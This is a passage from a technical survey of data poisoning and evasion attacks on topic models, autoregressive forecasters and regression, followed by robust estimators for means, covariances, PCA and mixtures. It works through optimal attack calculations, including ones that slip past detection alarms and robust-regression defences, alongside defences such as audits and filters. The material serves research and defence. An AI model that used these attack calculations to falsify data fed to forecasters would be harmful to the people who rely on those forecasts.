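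Mei and Zhu (2015), in *The Security of Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, looked for the smallest changes to a collection of documents that would make LDA produce topics of the attacker's choice. This requires solving one optimisation problem inside another, because each candidate change alters the fitted topics. Mei and Zhu treated the topics as an implicit function of the data to calculate how a small change in each word count would move them. The attacker adjusts the counts to move the topics towards the target, then repeats the calculation. The method finds a local optimum, so a better attack may exist. They demonstrated the attacks in experiments and discussed possible defences.

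A simplified calculation suggests that an attacker may need to add only a little text to change a topic. If a collection of 10,000 words had only one topic, the topic would roughly equal the word frequencies, and raising a word from 1% to 3% would take about 206 additional occurrences. If the target is one of several topics and accounts for a tenth of the text, about 21 occurrences could be enough, provided that LDA assigns them all to that topic. The attacker can make this more likely by adding one occurrence to each of 21 documents that the topic already dominates, which would also keep any single document from looking unusual.

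## Attacks designed against autoregressive forecasts, 2016–2026

Before 2016, research on deliberate attacks dealt mostly with classification and regression on independent examples. Statisticians knew that false values can distort an autoregression, but they usually assumed that these values occurred at random. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models*, Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016) calculated which false values bring a forecast closest to what an attacker wants. Despite its title, the paper describes an evasion attack, because the coefficients stay fixed and the attacker changes only the recent values that the forecaster feeds into the model.

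### Steering a fixed model

Their example is an AR(2) model with coefficients 0.5 and −0.6 and no constant. With values of 1 on Monday and 2 on Tuesday, the forecast for Wednesday is 0.5 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4. The forecaster then treats 0.4 as an observation to get −1 for Thursday, and repeats the step to get −0.74 for Friday. If an attacker raises Tuesday's value by 1, Wednesday's forecast rises to 0.9, while Thursday's and Friday's fall to −1.35 and −1.215.

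Every step is linear, so each forecast is a fixed weighted sum of the two inputs:

Wednesday = −0.6 × Monday + 0.5 × Tuesday

Thursday = −0.3 × Monday − 0.35 × Tuesday

Friday = 0.21 × Monday − 0.475 × Tuesday.

The forecasts are M(x + δ), where M is the matrix of these weights, x is the true inputs and δ is the attacker's changes. An attacker who can change each input by at most 1 maximizes Friday's forecast by adding 1 to Monday's input and subtracting 1 from Tuesday's, which raises the forecast from −0.74 to −0.055.

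More often the attacker has a target t for several days at once, and a matrix W of weights for how much each day matters. The attacker then minimises the weighted squared distance between M(x + δ) and t. Dropping the terms that don't depend on δ leaves a quadratic programme:

minimise ½δᵀQδ + cᵀδ subject to Gδ ≤ g,

with Q = MᵀWM and c = MᵀW(Mx − t).

This problem is convex, so standard software finds the best attack without getting stuck in a local optimum. G and g describe what the attacker can do. Someone who inflates a website's traffic with hijacked computers can add up to β false visits a day but can't remove real ones, so 0 ≤ δᵢ ≤ β. A trader who inflates past figures with a limited store of a commodity can only make changes up to a fixed sum. A paper mill that alters its own electricity use to mislead a forecaster has no fixed limit but pays for every change. If the cost is λδᵀHδ,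 the best attack is δ = −(Q + 2λH)⁻¹c.

An attacker cannot reach some targets even with an unlimited budget. Friday's forecast always equals half of Thursday's minus 0.6 times Wednesday's, so an attacker who gets forecasts of 1 for Wednesday and 10 for Thursday will get 4.4 for Friday. The target (1, 10, 10) is therefore impossible. The closest reachable forecasts are about −1.1, 11.7 and 6.5. To get them, the attacker would have to replace the inputs 1 and 2 with about −15 and −20. In an AR(d) model, an attacker with no budget limit can choose the first d forecasts freely, and those forecasts determine the rest.

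Keeping the coefficients secret gives little protection. Someone who knows that the model has two lags and that Tuesday's value was 2, and who sees the forecasts 0.4, −1 and −0.74, can solve two equations to find the coefficients, 0.5 and −0.6.

### Greedy and random attackers

Alfeld and colleagues compared the optimal attack with two simpler ones. A random attacker tries 100 sets of changes and keeps the best. A greedy attacker finds the best change to the latest value alone, then to the value before it, and so on, without revising changes already made.

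The greedy attack can fall well short because the best changes often work together. Suppose an attacker of the AR(2) model wants to leave Wednesday's forecast unchanged, lower Thursday's by 0.72 and lower Friday's by 0.36. Adding 1 to Monday's value and 1.2 to Tuesday's achieves this exactly. The greedy attacker adds only 0.71 to Tuesday's value, because a larger change would raise Wednesday's forecast too much, and then adds 0.71 to Monday's. Together, these changes lower Thursday's forecast by only 0.46.

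In simulations with five lags and seven forecasts, the attackers could change each input by up to a third of the standard deviation of the random shocks. On four models with 1,000 targets each, neither the greedy nor the random attack was consistently better than the other, and the optimal attack's advantage varied by model. Across 1,000 different models, the optimal attack did clearly better than both, and the greedy attack did slightly better than the random one.

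They also fitted an AR(5) model to 2014 US natural-gas prices, measured from their average, and forecast ten days ahead. One attacker wanted the forecast to peak at 0.15 on the fifth and tenth days, and another wanted dips of the same size on those days. Both could only raise past prices, by a total of at most 0.1. The first attacker came very close to the best reachable forecast on both days. The second produced the later dip but largely missed the earlier one. The model could produce a forecast with both dips, so the limits on the changes must have prevented it.

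### Moving the coefficients

A falsified input affects a fitted model's forecasts only while the model still uses it as input. In *Attacking Data Transforming Learners at Training Time*, Alfeld, Vartanian and colleagues (2019) designed an attack on the fitting, so that distorted coefficients continue to affect later forecasts. Their motivating case is a company that shifts profits between quarters so that a buyer who fits a model to its accounts will forecast rising profits.

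The difficulty is that the attacker changes a series, while least squares works on a table built from it. For a series a, b, c, d, e, f and a model with two lags, the table is:

| Target | One step back | Two steps back |
|---|---|---|
| f | e | d |
| e | d | c |
| d | c | b |
| c | b | a |

This is a Hankel matrix because each value repeats along a diagonal. Changing c alters one target and two predictors, each in a different row, as the p+1 rule for additive outliers implies. Earlier attacks on linear regression altered only the predictors or only the targets, so they could not handle this case.

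The attacker wants changes δ that bring the fitted coefficients θ as close as possible to a target θ*, measured by half the squared distance, while the Euclidean length of δ stays within a budget C. As in Mei and Zhu's attack on topic models, one optimisation problem lies inside another, and Alfeld and colleagues handle this by differentiating the condition that defines the fit. With X for the predictors and y for the targets, the least-squares coefficients satisfy

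Xᵀ(Xθ − y) = 0.

When the data change slightly, θ has to change so that this still holds, which gives

dθ = (XᵀX)⁻¹[Xᵀ(dy − dX θ) + dXᵀr],

where r = y − Xθ holds the residuals. The Hankel structure shows which entries of X and y move with each value of the series. Multiplying the two relationships gives the gradient of the attacker's loss. The attacker takes a small step along the downhill direction, shrinks δ back to length C if it has become too long, refits the model and repeats.

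For an AR(1) model without a constant, the formula shows what the attack does. Raising a value vₛ in the interior of the series changes the coefficient φ at a rate of

(vₛ₋₁ + vₛ₊₁ − 2φvₛ) / Σv²ₜ₋₁.

The attacker weakens the apparent link between one hour and the next by raising values that are already high relative to their neighbours and lowering those that are low. In the earlier example, where the true coefficient is 0.8, adding or subtracting three standard deviations at random in a scattered 5% of the hours cuts the estimate to 0.55. If the attacker instead chooses the signs by this rule, and recalculates them as the estimated coefficient falls, the estimate drops to about 0.47.

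Alfeld and colleagues tested the attack on 100 simulated series of 100 values, each from a different AR(7) model with shocks of standard deviation 1. They set 150 targets for each series, at three distances from the original coefficients. They reported mean losses, converted here into the typical (root-mean-square) distance remaining between the fitted coefficients and the target.

| Budget C | Target at 1.29 | Target at 1.40 | Target at 1.51 |
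|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.29 | 1.40 | 1.51 |
| 0.25 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 1.04 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.08 |

A budget of 0.25 spread over 100 values typically changes each value by only 0.025, far too little for any rule that clips or deletes outliers to detect. Even so, the coefficients moved about 0.4 closer to the nearest targets. The paper reports this shift as about 0.9 because it subtracts a loss based on squared distance from an unsquared distance. No attack brought the coefficients close to a target. The same budget should have less effect on a longer series, because the sum in the gradient's denominator grows with the number of values.

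### Attacking day by day

Both attacks assume that the attacker sees all the relevant values before changing any. Chen and Zhu (2019), in *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment*, studied an attacker who must act each day without knowing what comes next. This attacker changes the process itself rather than its record, for example by putting a heater in the warehouse. Without the attack, the process would move to f(xₜ) plus a random shock. The attacker adds a push uₜ, which acts as an innovation outlier.

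The attacker minimises the expected sum of two costs, the squared gaps between the forecasts and their targets, and λu² for each push. For a linear process this is the linear-quadratic control problem, which engineers use to steer machines at low cost, and the solution works backwards from the last day. Suppose the process is an AR(1) with coefficient φ, the forecaster uses the coefficient a, the current value is x, and only one push remains to bring the next forecast to y. The best push is

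u = a(y − aφx) / (a² + λ).

In the warehouse, the latest reading is x = 3 degrees above the mean of 20, and a and φ are both 0.78. With λ = 0.1, an intruder who wants a forecast of 25 degrees after the next reading does best to heat the air by about 3.5 degrees. This raises the next reading from about 22.3 to 25.8 degrees and the forecast from 21.8 to 24.6. The intruder stops short of 25 because the drawback of the extra heating would outweigh the benefit of gaining the last few tenths of a degree.

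On earlier days, the attacker must also account for the loss on all later days. That future loss is always a quadratic function of the recent values, so the best push is always a linear function of them. The attacker can calculate the coefficients in advance and apply them each day to the latest values.

An attacker who doesn't plan ahead can do worse than one who does nothing. In one simulation, an AR(3) process swung around zero and the attacker wanted the forecasts to swing half as far. Over 50 runs, the attacker's average loss was 133.9 with no attack, 11.5 with the optimal attack and 1,492 with a greedy attack that considered only the next forecast. The greedy attacker's pushes left the process in states that took ever larger pushes to correct.

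In the test closest to real data, Chen and Zhu simulated quarterly growth in US real gross national product from a model fitted to data from 1947 to 1991, instead of replaying the historical record. The model's equations change with recent growth, so the linear solution doesn't apply directly. The attacker instead used an approximation to plan several quarters ahead, carried out only the next push, and then planned again. It aimed to bring every forecast of growth in the final quarter close to 1%. In units of 10⁻⁴, the average loss was 6.87 with no attack, 3.23 for the greedy attacker and 3.03 for the planner, so planning added little here. In one run, the planner raised growth by 5.9 percentage points in a single quarter, while the model's ordinary shocks have standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.3 points.

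An attacker who knows neither the process nor the forecasting model can learn both by observation. In another simulation, the attacker observed 17 steps, fitted linear models to the process and the published forecasts, and kept refitting them during the attack. After a few chaotic steps, it brought the forecasts near the target, even though the true process was not linear. Its average cost was 4.20, against 1.43 for an attacker who knew both the process and the forecasting model.

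*INTARG* (Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on neural forecasters that runs in real time and stores only a limited stretch of past data. It alters the data only when the model is confident and the expected damage is large. By altering fewer than 10% of the time steps, it raised the forecast error to as much as 2.42 times its normal level.

### Budgets, audits and alarms

Limiting the attacker's budget, for instance through legal penalties or closer inspection, works well for a fixed linear model. If the changes must stay within a given Euclidean length, the largest possible squared shift in the forecasts grows with the square of that length, so halving the budget cuts the squared shift by three quarters. In the natural-gas data, the greedy and random attacks also came closer to the optimal one as the budget shrank, so an attacker gained less by calculating the optimal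 attack. Limiting the budget is less effective against the fitting attack. In the AR(7) results table, cutting the budget from 2 to 0.25 still leaves the attacker with about three quarters of the shift toward the nearest targets.

Auditing means checking some of the inputs independently. In *Explicit Defense Actions Against Test-Set Attacks*, Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2017) let the forecaster verify one day's value and assumed that the attacker knows which day it will be. The forecaster doesn't know the attacker's target, so it prepares for the attack that would shift the forecasts most. For a linear model, this worst case doesn't depend on the data. It equals the square of the attacker's budget times the square of the largest singular value of M, the matrix that maps changes in the inputs to changes in the forecasts. The largest singular value is the most M can stretch an input of length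 one. Auditing a day removes its column from M.

In the AR(2) example with a budget of 1, the worst squared shift over the three forecasts is 0.85 without an audit, 0.60 if the forecaster audits Monday and 0.49 if Tuesday. Auditing Tuesday is better, but it removes only 42% of the damage. On models of ten futures markets, including gold, natural gas and the Russian rouble, the best audit removed from 78% to more than 97% of it. In all ten models, the latest day had the largest coefficient and was the best day to audit.

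Among 10,000 random stationary autoregressive models with five lags, the best day for an attacker to corrupt was the latest day in about 49% and the day with the largest coefficient in about 55%. In about 24% it was neither, so forecasters should calculate the worst case for each day, which takes very little computing time.

A forecaster who audits the newest value every day eventually checks every value, so for these markets the defence amounts to securing the data source. The defence also depends on the audit finding a false value. The audit would find none against Chen and Zhu's attacker, because the heater has actually warmed the warehouse and the thermometer reading is correct.

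A cheaper option is an alarm that sounds when new values no longer fit the model. Naveiro (2021), in *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models*, tested one against an attacker who knows how it works. For each new value, the alarm divides the probability that the current model gave it by the probability under an alternative model, and calls the ratio Hₜ. It then tracks

Vₜ = Hₜ × min(1, Vₜ₋₁),

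so that a run of slightly surprising values can trigger it as well as a single very surprising one.

In one experiment, a supermarket used 70 days of sales to decide how much of a product to stock for a weekend. The best order was 136 units, and the attacker wanted to reduce it to at most 116. The smallest falsification that achieved this would have set off the alarm. An attack designed to keep Vₜ high also reduced the order to 116, but did not set off the alarm, because it gradually lowered the sales figures for the three preceding weekends. The size of a change is a poor guide to whether anyone will notice it, yet most of these attacks limit only its size.

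*Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems* (Russo, 2022) reached a similar conclusion for least-squares fits to time-dependent data, with an attack that passes the classical residual tests. Anand and Pappas add that a limit on size can also exclude dangerous attacks. In some models, an attacker can drive the hidden state to large values while the quantity the detector measures stays small.

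### Choosing a model that is harder to steer

Alfeld and colleagues also suggested in 2017 that a forecaster could compare several models and use the one with the smallest worst-case shift in its forecasts, but they did not test this. Taken literally, the rule favours a model that always forecasts the mean, because an attacker cannot change its forecasts by altering the inputs. A useful rule must also account for ordinary forecast errors.

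In this example, an AR(1) series has variance 1 and a true coefficient of 0.8, and an attacker can shift the latest reading by half a standard deviation. A forecaster might reduce the coefficient to 0.64 so that the false reading counts for less. The table gives the mean squared error of the next forecast.

| Attacker | Coefficient 0.8 | Coefficient 0.64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Shifts the reading up or down at random | 0.52 | 0.49 |
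| Always shifts the reading toward the mean | 0.52 | 0.57 |

Reducing the coefficient lowers the forecast error caused by an attacker who ignores the true reading, but raises it if the attacker sees the reading first. The smaller coefficient already pulls forecasts too close to the mean, and the informed attacker adds to that error. For shifts up to about 0.8 standard deviations, no coefficient below 0.8 does better against this attacker than 0.8 itself. In this example, changing the coefficient doesn't make the forecasts more secure, so the forecaster has to protect the reading instead.

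### Stealthy poisoning and robust regression

Robust regression is the obvious defence for the fitting stage, and it did well against random multipliers in the load-forecasting experiments. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) tested such defences against an attacker who did not know which one was in use and who did less damage in order to make the false points look ordinary. The defences included Huber's regression and TRIM, which repeatedly refits the model to the points with the smallest errors, much as least trimmed squares does.

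Most of the defences gave poor protection, and against the stealthiest attacks they often produced larger errors than ordinary regression with no defence. This is probably because many modest false points can pull the fit toward themselves until some genuine points have larger residuals than the false ones. A method that uses large residuals to identify false points then discards or downweights good data. In one artificial example, TRIM began to fail when about 24% of the data was false, even though it was given the number of false points.

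Their own defence, BayesClean, estimates how uncertain each prediction is and rejects points that lie too far outside that range. False points that conflict with genuine ones increase the estimated uncertainty, which widens the range and makes the method less likely to reject good data. BayesClean did better than most alternatives once false points exceeded roughly 20 to 30% of the data. These tests did not include false points designed to beat BayesClean.

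These experiments used independent rows, split at random to remove any effect of time. It is an open question whether stealthy poisoning defeats the robust ARMA estimators as easily, although those estimators also leave modest errors unchanged.

In a backdoor attack on a neural forecaster, the poisoned model forecasts normally until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed one such attack in *Beyond Immediate Activation*. To train the model to do this, the attacker has to plant similar false outcomes after many triggers in the training data. In *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026) used that repetition to find the affected series and replace the false outcomes before training.

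## Robust means, covariances, principal components and mixtures in many dimensions, 2010–2026

Until 2016, the robust estimators available for data with many columns either took too long to compute or lost accuracy as the number of columns grew. One slow estimator is the Tukey median, a point with many data points on both sides of every plane through it. It tolerates a constant share of false points for any number of columns, but the best known algorithms for it take time exponential in that number. Huber complained in 1997 that existing high-breakdown methods seemed impractical even for a regression with 2,000 rows and 50 columns. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, gave the first efficient algorithms whose error does not depend on the number of columns.

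### Error that grows with the number of columns

In a large sample of normal data with d independent columns, each with a standard deviation of 1, Huber contamination with ε = 10% lets an adversary move the median of one column by 0.14. By giving the false points very high values in every column, the adversary can move all d medians by 0.14 at once. Together the medians then miss the true centre by 0.14√d, which is 1.4 in 100 dimensions and 14 in 10,000. No estimator can guarantee an error below 0.14, but this lower bound is the same in every dimension, and the Tukey median comes within a constant factor of it.

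Seeing the sample helps the adversary less with 100 columns than with one. In a single column, overwriting the lowest tenth of the data moved the median by 0.25. With 100 columns, different rows are lowest in different columns, so no choice of rows removes the low values from all of them. The adversary's best choice raises the total error from 1.4 to about 1.6, whereas moving every column's median by 0.25 would raise it to 2.5.

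The spatial median, which ANTIDOTE used as its centre, is easy to compute, but its worst-case error also grows with √d. In this example, false points far away in one direction move it by about 1.1.

Deleting distant points doesn't protect the mean either. A genuine point in 100 dimensions typically lies about 10 units from the centre, because the squared deviations in all the columns add up, so a false point can lie 10 units away and look ordinary. If a tenth of the data are false points lying 10 units away in the same direction, they move the mean by 1. In d dimensions, a fraction ε of false points can move it by ε√d. Bahng and Zhang use this attack to explain why a limit on distance from the centre fails.

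### The filter

Each false point in that attack looks ordinary, but together they stretch the data in one direction. The variance along that direction is 9.9, compared with about 1 in every other direction. An adversary cannot avoid this. If a share ε of the points lies on average m units from the genuine mean in some direction, the mean moves by δ = εm, and the false points add at least

ε(1−ε)m² = (1−ε)δ²/ε

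to the variance in that direction. With ε = 10%, moving the mean by 1 adds at least 9.

Diakonikolas and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called the filter. For data whose true variance is 1 in every direction, it works as follows:

1. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of the points that remain.
2. Find the direction with the largest variance, which is the first principal direction.
3. If the variance there is close to 1, return the mean and stop.
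4. Otherwise, project the points onto that direction and find a distance from the mean beyond which there are many more points than genuine data would produce.
5. Remove the points beyond that distance and go back to step 1.

If the false tenth of the data lies only 3 units out in one direction and looks genuine in all the others, the mean is off by 0.3 and the variance in that direction is 1.71. Discarding points more than 2.5 units from the mean in that direction removes all the false points and 1.6% of the genuine ones, and reduces the error in the mean to about 0.03.

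The proof relies on two facts. First, the filter removes points only when more lie beyond the cut-off than genuine data would produce, so a large part of what it removes is false. The number of genuine points lost therefore stays in proportion to εn, where n is the sample size. Second, once the filter stops, any remaining false points add little variance in any direction, so they cannot have moved the mean far.

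An adversary who sees the sample can still hide a moderate shift. Overwriting the lowest tenth of the points along some direction removes their contribution to the variance and raises the mean, so the false points can add some variance back without exceeding the filter's threshold. If the filter accepts any variance up to 1, an adversary with ε = 10% can move the mean by up to 0.39 and pass the first check. The median is better for a single column, where it shifts by at most 0.25. But in 100 dimensions the filter still limits the shift to 0.39, while the column-by-column median can be off by 1.6.

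A slower version of the method keeps every point and gives each a weight of at most 1/((1−ε)n). It uses convex optimisation to search for weights that bring the weighted covariance matrix close to the expected one.

### Error rates and sample sizes

*Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) reduced the amount of data the filter needs and extended it to distributions with heavier tails. The table gives the paper's guarantees under strong contamination, omitting constant factors, and logarithmic factors in the sample size.

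| Estimate | Genuine data | Error | At ε = 10% | Sample size | At ε = 10%, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Tails no heavier than normal, variance 1 in every direction | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.15 | d/ε² | 10,000 |
| Mean | Variance at most 1 in every direction | √ε | 0.32 | d/ε | 1,000 |
| Covariance | Normal | ε log(1/ε) | 0.23 | d²/ε² | 1,000,000 |

The error in the covariance estimate is measured relative to the true covariance matrix. To estimate the covariance, the filter searches for a combination of products of columns that varies too much, so it uses fourth moments instead of second moments.

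The error of √ε in the second row is unavoidable, as an example from Bahng and Zhang shows. Suppose a quantity is 3.16 in a tenth of cases and 0 otherwise, so that its mean is 0.32 and its variance 0.9. An adversary with ε = 10% can overwrite all the high values with zeros. The sample then looks like one from a quantity that is always 0, so no method can tell whether the true mean is 0.32 or 0. Normally distributed data allow a smaller error because genuine extreme values are rare.

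For normal data, an algorithm with unlimited computing time could reduce the error to order ε. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart later gave evidence that efficient algorithms cannot remove the logarithmic factor from the error under strong contamination. All these theorems assume independent rows, but the rows of a time series are not independent.

Lai, Rao and Vempala independently found a similar result. Their paper, *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (2016), covers distributions with bounded fourth moments, a wider class than the first version of the filter covered. When the variance is the same in every direction, its error bounds are within a factor of about √log d of the best possible. That factor is 2.1 in 100 dimensions and 3.7 in a million, far smaller than √d.

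### The filter in practice

When Diakonikolas and colleagues implemented the 2016 filter directly, it often removed no outliers because the cut-offs in the proof were too cautious. They instead searched for a cut-off at which the filter removes between half and one and a half times the expected share of outliers. They also measured distances from the median along each direction, since the outliers may have moved the mean. These changes are heuristics that the theorems do not cover, and the search requires a rough estimate of ε.

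In simulations with ε = 10% and 100 to 400 dimensions, the modified filter's estimate of the mean was almost as accurate as the mean of the genuine points alone. The errors of the ordinary mean, the spatial median and simple deletion all grew with the dimension. Lai, Rao and Vempala's method was much more accurate than those three but less accurate than the filter.

For covariance matrices at ε = 5%, the filter's additional error was about 0.0001 in the highest dimensions tested, compared with 0.1 to 2 for Lai, Rao and Vempala's method. In 100 dimensions the filter used 20,000 points, while the theory's sample size of d²/ε² would be 4 million. But the false points came from fixed distributions, such as one that put them all at zero, and were not chosen to pass the filter. The results therefore show that the theory's sample sizes can be larger than necessary for such noise, but not how much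 damage an adversary could do.

Like trimmed clustering, the filter can remove a small genuine group because it looks like contamination. PCA on the genes of 1,387 Europeans produces a plot that resembles a map of Europe. Diakonikolas and colleagues reduced the data to 20 columns and added a small share of false points, which destroyed the resemblance. The filter largely restored it, but also removed some of the real people, especially from Eastern Europe and Turkey, which had only four people in the data.

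### Median-of-means

For a single column, median-of-means is a much simpler estimator that can also achieve the √ε rate. It splits the data at random into k equal blocks, takes the mean of each, and returns the median of those means. De Juan and Mazuelas worked out when this method is the best possible under strong contamination, up to constant factors. In their results, the part of the error that more data cannot remove has the following order.

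| Genuine data | Best possible | Median-of-means | Both at ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite variance | √ε | √ε | 0.10 and 0.10 |
| Infinite variance, finite moment of order 1.5 | ε^(1/3) | ε^(1/3) | 0.22 and 0.22 |
| Tails no heavier than normal, possibly skewed | ε√log(1/ε) | ε^(2/3) | 0.02 and 0.05 |
| Symmetric, including normal and Student's t | ε | ε | 0.01 and 0.01 |

The symmetric class also requires a finite variance and enough data near the centre. De Juan and Mazuelas prove the third row's lower limit for median-of-means only for a somewhat wider class of distributions, but their simulations suggest that it holds here too.

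The analyst has to choose k to suit the data. A false point can spoil the mean of its block, so k must be more than twice the number of false points. With 10,000 values and ε = 1%, there may be 100 false points, and 250 blocks of 40 would be a safe choice for heavy-tailed data. But if the data are actually normal, the adversary can move the estimate by as much as 0.20 standard deviations. The ordinary median, which is the same estimator with blocks of one value, would limit the shift to 0.025.

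But the median is a poor substitute for the mean when data are skewed. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, the median is 0.69 even without an adversary. Averaging within blocks reduces this bias, but larger blocks make each false point more harmful. For skewed data with light tails, the best compromise is about ε^(2/3)n blocks, or 464 in this example.

In existing proofs, median-of-means also tolerates more corruption than the alternatives. For data with finite variance, the proofs cover ε up to 40% for median-of-means, 36% for a type of M-estimator that Catoni proposed, and 13% for the trimmed mean. However, the trimmed mean needs no adjustment for the type of distribution.

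### Principal components when noise hides the outliers

In *Principal Component Analysis with Contaminated Data*, published before the filter existed, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2010) studied false points that look ordinary. They considered data with about as many columns as rows, in which each genuine point is a signal in a few directions plus noise in every column.

Suppose the data have 10,000 columns with noise of standard deviation 1, and the signal has a standard deviation of 10 along one direction. Noise alone places each genuine point about 100 units from the centre. An adversary replaces a tenth of the data with points only 40 units out along a different direction, half on each side of the centre. A rule that deletes distant points would delete genuine ones first. The variance is about 161 along the adversary's direction and 91 along the signal, so PCA returns the adversary's direction.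 In Xu and colleagues' simulations, some robust methods did worse than ordinary PCA for this reason.

Their own method alternates between PCA and randomly removing points, which produces a series of candidate subspaces. With high probability at least one candidate is good, and a robust estimate of the variance along its directions identifies it. The method has a breakdown point of 50% and recovers the exact subspace as the share of false points tends to zero. These results require the signal strength to grow without limit as the number of columns increases, though it may grow slowly.

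### Corrupted cells and corrupted rows

The best-known method called robust PCA solves a different problem. Candès, Li, Ma and Wright (2011) write the data matrix as L + S, where L has low rank, meaning that a few directions explain it fully, and S is zero in most cells. They find the two parts by minimising

‖L‖* + λ‖S‖₁,

where ‖L‖* is the sum of the singular values of L and ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in S. The false values can be arbitrarily large, but they must be spread evenly over the table so that no row is entirely false.

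Xu and colleagues pointed out that an adversary who replaces whole rows violates this assumption. An intruder who falsifies every reading from one sensor also violates it, because the false cells fill a column. Methods for corrupted rows fail on scattered false cells, because corrupting a random 5% of the cells in a table with 50 columns spoils about 92% of the rows. The name "robust PCA" is therefore of little use to an analyst who doesn't know the type of corruption involved.

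### Fast robust PCA with guarantees

For corrupted rows, efficient algorithms with nearly optimal error appeared around 2020, but their running time grew with nd². Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *Nearly-Linear Time and Streaming Algorithms for Outlier-Robust PCA*, reduced this to about nd/ε². Given about d/ε² points under strong contamination, their algorithm returns a direction u with

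uᵀΣu ≥ (1 − O(ε log(1/ε))) ‖Σ‖,

where Σ is the true covariance matrix and ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance in any direction. The genuine data must have mean zero and light tails. An earlier near-linear algorithm lost accuracy as d grew and needed a gap between the variances.

The basic procedure is again a filter. It finds the direction with the largest variance in the corrupted data and robustly estimates the variance of the genuine points along it. If the two variances are close, the direction is good, because a small share of false points cannot greatly reduce the variance in any direction. If they differ, the algorithm removes the points responsible and repeats the process.

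An adversary can slow this down by spreading false points over many perpendicular directions, so that each round removes only a few. The 2023 algorithm instead projects the data onto a random mixture of the leading directions, which is likely to expose false points in any of them. A version for data that arrive one point at a time needs memory of about d/ε instead of d²/ε², but its guarantee holds only if the adversary fixes the corrupted distribution in advance.

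The gain in speed depends on ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, nd/ε² is smaller than nd² only when ε is above 1/√d, which is about 3% for 1,000 columns.

Most uses of PCA need several directions. The obvious approach, deflation, finds one direction, removes it from the data and repeats. Jambulapati, Kumar and colleagues (2024) proved in *Black-Box k-to-1-PCA Reductions* that if each step captures at least a share 1−γ of the largest remaining variance, the k directions together capture at least a share 1−γ of the most total variance that any k directions could. Researchers had long believed that the errors would accumulate unless the variances were well separated. Applied to the 2023 algorithm, deflation keeps the loss at order ε log(1/ε) and multiplies the running time by about k.

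A guarantee about total variance can permit the loss of a weak component. If the four leading variances are 100, 10, 5 and 1, a 5% loss is 5.8, more than the variance of the third component. Jambulapati and colleagues also studied a stricter measure, which requires the directions to be nearly right. Deflation stays accurate by that measure only under certain conditions, and they give a counterexample with two components in three dimensions.

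Both papers are theoretical, so they don't show how the algorithms perform on real data. Their guarantees also hold only if the share of false rows is limited, whereas the attackers in ANTIDOTE could add traffic in most time slots.

Novikov (2025), in *Nearly Optimal Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation Beyond Gaussians*, extended the accuracy known for normal data to elliptical distributions, which are stretched versions of distributions that look the same in every direction. Some have tails so heavy that they have no mean. The method uses only each point's direction from the centre, so no point gains influence by being far away. It recovers the shape of the distribution with an error of order ε log(1/ε), provided ε is not too small for the dimension and no direction dominates the total spread. If the largest variance exceeds the next by a relative gap γ, the first principal direction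 has an error of order ε log(1/ε)/γ. The method needs about d²/ε² points, d times as many as the 2023 PCA algorithm.

### Mixtures of normal distributions

In a high-dimensional mixture, the distance between two points is an unreliable guide to whether they belong to the same cluster, even without an adversary. Suppose two round normal clusters in 100 dimensions have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and centres 4 units apart. Two points are typically 14.1 units apart if they come from the same cluster and 14.7 if they don't, a difference smaller than the random variation. When the points are projected onto the line through the centres, however, only 2.3% of each cluster falls on the wrong side of the midpoint. An algorithm therefore has to find that line, and an adversary can make it harder to find by adding false points.

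The 2016 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues includes an algorithm that learns a mixture of k round clusters under strong contamination. The total variation distance between the learned mixture and the true one is at most of order √ε, times a polynomial in k and logarithmic factors. The sample size is polynomial in k, d and 1/ε, and the running time is polynomial when k is fixed. The clusters do not have to be well separated, because the guarantee applies to the mixture as a whole. If two clusters nearly coincide, the algorithm may approximate their combined distribution well without identifying either cluster.

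Assigning points to clusters does require separation. One approach treats everything outside a given cluster as contamination. With four equal clusters and ε = 10%, a strong adversary can take all the replaced points from one cluster and reduce it to 15% of the data. The other 85% then counts as contamination, so no method can return a single reliable centre for that cluster. But list-decodable learning can return a short list of candidates, in this case a small multiple of seven, that includes one near each true centre. According to Bahng and Zhang, a single point known to be genuine is enough to choose the right candidate from such a list.

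In 2018, three groups used related methods to separate k round clusters whose centres are at least k^γ standard deviations apart, for any fixed γ above zero. A smaller γ requires more data and time. By 2022, Liu and Moitra, and Bakshi and colleagues, had developed polynomial-time algorithms for a fixed number of clusters with arbitrary covariance matrices.

Zhang and Singer (2026), in *Robust Moment-Based Estimation via Spectral Gradient Reweighting*, used a more practical method, which fits a mixture by adjusting its parameters until its moments, such as the averages of products of columns, match those of the data. Each data point pulls the parameters in some direction, and the method gives less weight to points that add excess variance to these pulls. It does these calculations in the space of the parameters, which is usually much smaller than the full set of moments.

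Their proof covers ε below one third and bounds the error only near the true parameters, so the fit needs a good starting point. They tested the reweighting step alone on 600 simulated points in 10 dimensions, with the false points in a tight cluster 8 units away. Even when 40% of the points were false, the error differed by less than 0.0001 from the error of averaging only the genuine points. The method was given ε, and the false cluster was easy to separate, so a subtler attack would be a harder test. In their mixture experiments, the full method did substantially better than moment-based fits without reweighting.

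### When seeing the data makes the adversary stronger

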